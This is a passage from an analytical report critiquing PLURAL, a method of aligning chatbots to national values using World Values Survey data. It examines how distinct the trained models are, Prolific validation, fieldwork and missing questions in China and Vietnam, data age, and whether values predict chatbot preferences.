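It is less clear whether the answers have to come from the right country. On the seven-point scale, the real profiles of the five countries differed by an average of 0.494 points, but the five trained models differed by only 0.089. The model trained on Indian answers was 0.943 points from India's profile, compared with 1.304 before training. A model 0.089 points away from that one is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032 points from India's profile, which is still 21% closer than before training. So training on Japanese or Zimbabwean answers would probably have achieved about three quarters of the improvement for India.

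The researchers found that another training method kept up to 30% of the differences between countries instead of 18%, so the loss is partly due to the method. But a developer who trained a "Chinese" model this way might get one that differs little from the "Brazilian" one. Middle managers are also an odd benchmark for a project meant to represent whole populations, because they are among the easiest people to reach with an online survey.

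Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 Prolific workers in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of values in their country. The workers chose the PLURAL model's reply over the original model's 66% of the time. The share was above 70% in India and Japan, but in Brazil it was 58%, which could be chance. In India, but not in Brazil, the PLURAL model also did significantly better than a model trained on Community Alignment.

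The project was designed to avoid the limits of crowdwork platforms, but the researchers still needed one, Prolific, to check whether it had worked. Of the 68 Indian judges, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Prolific did not have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, so the researchers could not run the check there. They would probably have the same trouble in China and Russia, which are not on Prolific's ordinary list.

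### Who knocks on the door

PLURAL's value in censored countries depends on the World Values Survey's interviews. In the comparison with Global Dialogues, the survey matched the world's age distribution and rural share much better, but not its distribution across countries. Its interviews normally take place in the respondent's home, though about 15% of those in the 2017–2022 round were conducted online, by post or by telephone.

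Local teams do the fieldwork for the World Values Survey, which credits its 2018 survey in China to the Center for Public Opinion Research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Interviewers questioned a probability sample of adults in person and entered their answers on a computer, according to the World Database of Happiness in *European/World Values Survey* (2021).

How a team chooses households affects who can take part. In one earlier Chinese round, according to the World Values Survey, researchers picked households from official registration lists and left out six provinces, mainly to save money. The six had only 5.1% of the population, but they included Tibet and Xinjiang, so the survey missed most Tibetans and Uyghurs. In another round, the team used satellite positioning to select areas instead, so that it could include migrants (World Values Survey, 2018).

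The commercial firm Indochina Research interviewed 1,200 people in Vietnam, with funding from a project at the University of Southampton. In the World Values Survey file, 65% of them lived in rural areas, about the same share as in Vietnam's 2019 census. Interviewers recorded 26% of respondents as not interested in the interview, and an online study would probably have missed most of these people.

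Someone else could follow the conversation in 22% of the Vietnamese interviews. Neighbours or relatives within earshot can make a person cautious even if she trusts the interviewer. The experiments in Russia and China suggest that some people hide their opinions.

The authorities may influence a survey before interviews begin. The World Values Survey has its secretariat in Vienna, so under China's rules for foreign-related surveys, officials probably had a chance to object to its questionnaire.

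### Questions missing from the files

The World Values Survey file for China lacks 43 of the round's roughly 290 standard questions. The missing questions include:

- confidence in the United Nations, NATO, the World Health Organization and other international bodies
- whether elections are fair, and whether people vote in national ones
- how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives, along with other questions about safety in the neighbourhood
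- what Amnesty International works on
- whether people worry about a civil war
- where the respondent and her parents were born.

Officials may have objected to some of these questions, but censorship is an unlikely reason for dropping one about a mother's birthplace. The Chinese team may have wanted a shorter interview, or seen little point in asking about national elections. The file also does not show whether interviewers skipped a question or somebody removed the answers later.

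Many sensitive questions remain in the Chinese file. Interviewers asked about confidence in the government, corruption among state officials, respect for human rights and how democratically the country is run.

Vietnam's file has far fewer gaps. It includes the questions about fair elections, police interference and Amnesty International, but lacks two about organising political events online and encouraging others online to take political action. The Vietnamese team added dozens of questions about whether politicians are honest and competent. It also asked two groups how many world leaders on a list they trusted, which looks like a list experiment. According to the World Values Survey, Iran's file includes the question about the World Health Organization that China's lacks.

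The questions missing from the Chinese data affect PLURAL little, because most ask about facts, experiences or confidence in institutions, and Agarwal and colleagues' filter would have removed many of them anyway. Respondents' caution in answering the remaining questions is a bigger problem, and a list of variables cannot show it.

### How old the answers are

The interviews in all four countries took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022:

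| Country | Interviews | Some of what has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2017–18 | full-scale invasion of Ukraine, mobilisation |
| China | 2018 | pandemic lockdowns, spread of domestic chatbots |
| Vietnam | December 2019 to January 2020 | the pandemic |
| Iran | spring 2020 | nationwide protests, two wars, months of blackout |

Beliefs about how to raise children probably change slowly, so answers from 2018 may still reflect them well. Views on religion, the army or surveillance could have changed much faster. The survey's next round was planned for 2024 to 2026, and PLURAL's procedure could use the new answers once they are available.

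New interviews would not settle every dispute. If PLURAL added Iran, its Iranian respondents would be far more religious than those in GAMAAN's later online poll, and examples generated from either group would look equally convincing.

### Can values predict what people want from a chatbot?

PLURAL assumes that a person's values determine which reply she would choose. Zhang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. They used two scales that clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey, but the same scales hardly separated the five countries' choices between chatbot replies. They concluded that researchers should ask people about chatbots directly instead of relying on older surveys of values.

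An invented example shows how large the error could be. In country A, 80% of people hold traditional values, compared with 30% in country B. In both countries, 55% of traditional people and 45% of secular people prefer the more traditional of two chatbot replies.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People with traditional values | 80% | 30% |
| Generated data: prefer the traditional reply | 80% | 30% |
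| Real people: prefer the traditional reply | 53% | 48% |

The survey is perfectly accurate in both countries, but the generated data shows a 50-point gap when the real gap is 5 points. Interviewing more people would not help, because the error comes from assuming that everyone chooses the reply that matches their values.

The link is probably stronger for the kind of question PLURAL contains. A person's values may matter a lot when she asks whether to leave her job to care for her parents, but little when she wants a headline for a holiday blog. PLURAL is therefore more believable on family duty than on whether a reply should be short, cautious or funny, which the survey did not ask about.

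The survey has no questions about AI, but interviewers in China asked whether the government has the right to film people in public, monitor their emails and collect information about them without their knowledge. Anthropic's interviews had few or no answers from mainland China about surveillance, whereas this survey has 3,036 respondents there. A developer could use their answers to estimate how many people accept police cameras, but would still have to guess how many want a chatbot to help the police identify the people filmed.
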